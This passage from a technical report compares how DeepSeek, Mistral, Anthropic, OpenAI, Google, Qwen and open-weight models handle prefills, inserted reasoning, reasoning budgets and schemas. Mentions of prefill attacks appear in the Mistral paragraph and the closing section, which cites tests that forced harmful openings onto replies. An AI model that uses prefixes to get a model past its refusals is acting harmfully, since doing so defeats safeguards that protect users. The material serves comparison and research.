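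DeepSeek has four effort settings, one of which turns thinking off, but no token budget for reasoning. Its JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema. If the output isn't recognisable as JSON, the API replaces it with spaces, so the developer may receive a reply that looks empty. DeepSeek also offers strict schemas for tool inputs, in beta.

Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* shows a short prefix replacing an entire system prompt. The prompt told an older Mistral model to answer as a pirate and only in French, and the prefix was three words meaning "French Pirate Assistant". Mistral advises against relying on the prefix alone, because the answers can become unpredictable, and recommends using it with a system prompt. Mistral also uses a prefix about care and respect to resist a jailbreak, and notes that the same method can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.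 These are single demonstrations without success rates.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Google accept prefixes. In May 2026, LiteLLM listed only DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as accepting them. But the list leaves out Groq, which has its own guide to prefilling the open models it hosts, and Alibaba, whose *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes the same feature for its Qwen models. The absence of OpenAI and Google is therefore weak evidence that they don't allow prefixes. DigitalOcean's *How to Use Reasoning with the Chat Completions and Responses API* shows that OpenAI's request format uses an effort level for reasoning. Lee and colleagues showed with GPT-5.4 nano that OpenAI's models can also work under an enforced format.

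In the table, a dash means that the documentation cited for that system doesn't settle the point.

| System | Force the answer's opening | Insert reasoning | Set a reasoning budget | Require a schema | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No | Effort level only | Yes | 7 and 24 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No | Yes, in tokens (deprecated) | Yes | 24 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, with thinking off | No | Yes, in tokens | Yes | 24 Nov 2026 |
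| DeepSeek | Yes (beta) | Yes (beta) | Effort level only | For tool inputs (beta) | 18 Nov 2026 |
| Mistral | Yes | – | – | – | 6 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not on LiteLLM's list | – | Effort level | Yes | April and May 2026 |
| Google Gemini | Not on LiteLLM's list | – | – | – | 19 May 2026 |
| Qwen on Alibaba Cloud | Yes | – | – | – | April 2025 |
| Open weights on the operator's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doesn't depend on a provider |

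### Why open weights keep every operation

Anthropic's restrictions work because its own software checks each request before passing it to the model. The weights can't enforce such a rule, since they compute the next token from whatever sequence they receive. Anyone who downloads a model also controls the software that runs it, so they can perform every operation in the table.

Official controls for open models also often work through the chat template. In an NVIDIA example for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, the developer turns thinking on and chooses an effort level by passing both settings to the template. An operator who wants a different setting can edit the template, as tomasmcm did for QwQ-32B.

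Customers of a hosted open model can use only the controls that the host offers. Huawei Cloud lets them start DeepSeek-V3.2's answer with the first characters of a Python function, but SiliconFlow's prefix option doesn't work with DeepSeek-R1. Customers who need a missing control can look for another host or, if they can afford the hardware, run the weights themselves.

Developers also can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, so researchers now have to apply for access to repeat Zhang and colleagues' tests, which forced harmful openings onto its replies. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3.1 can run the same kind of test without permission.
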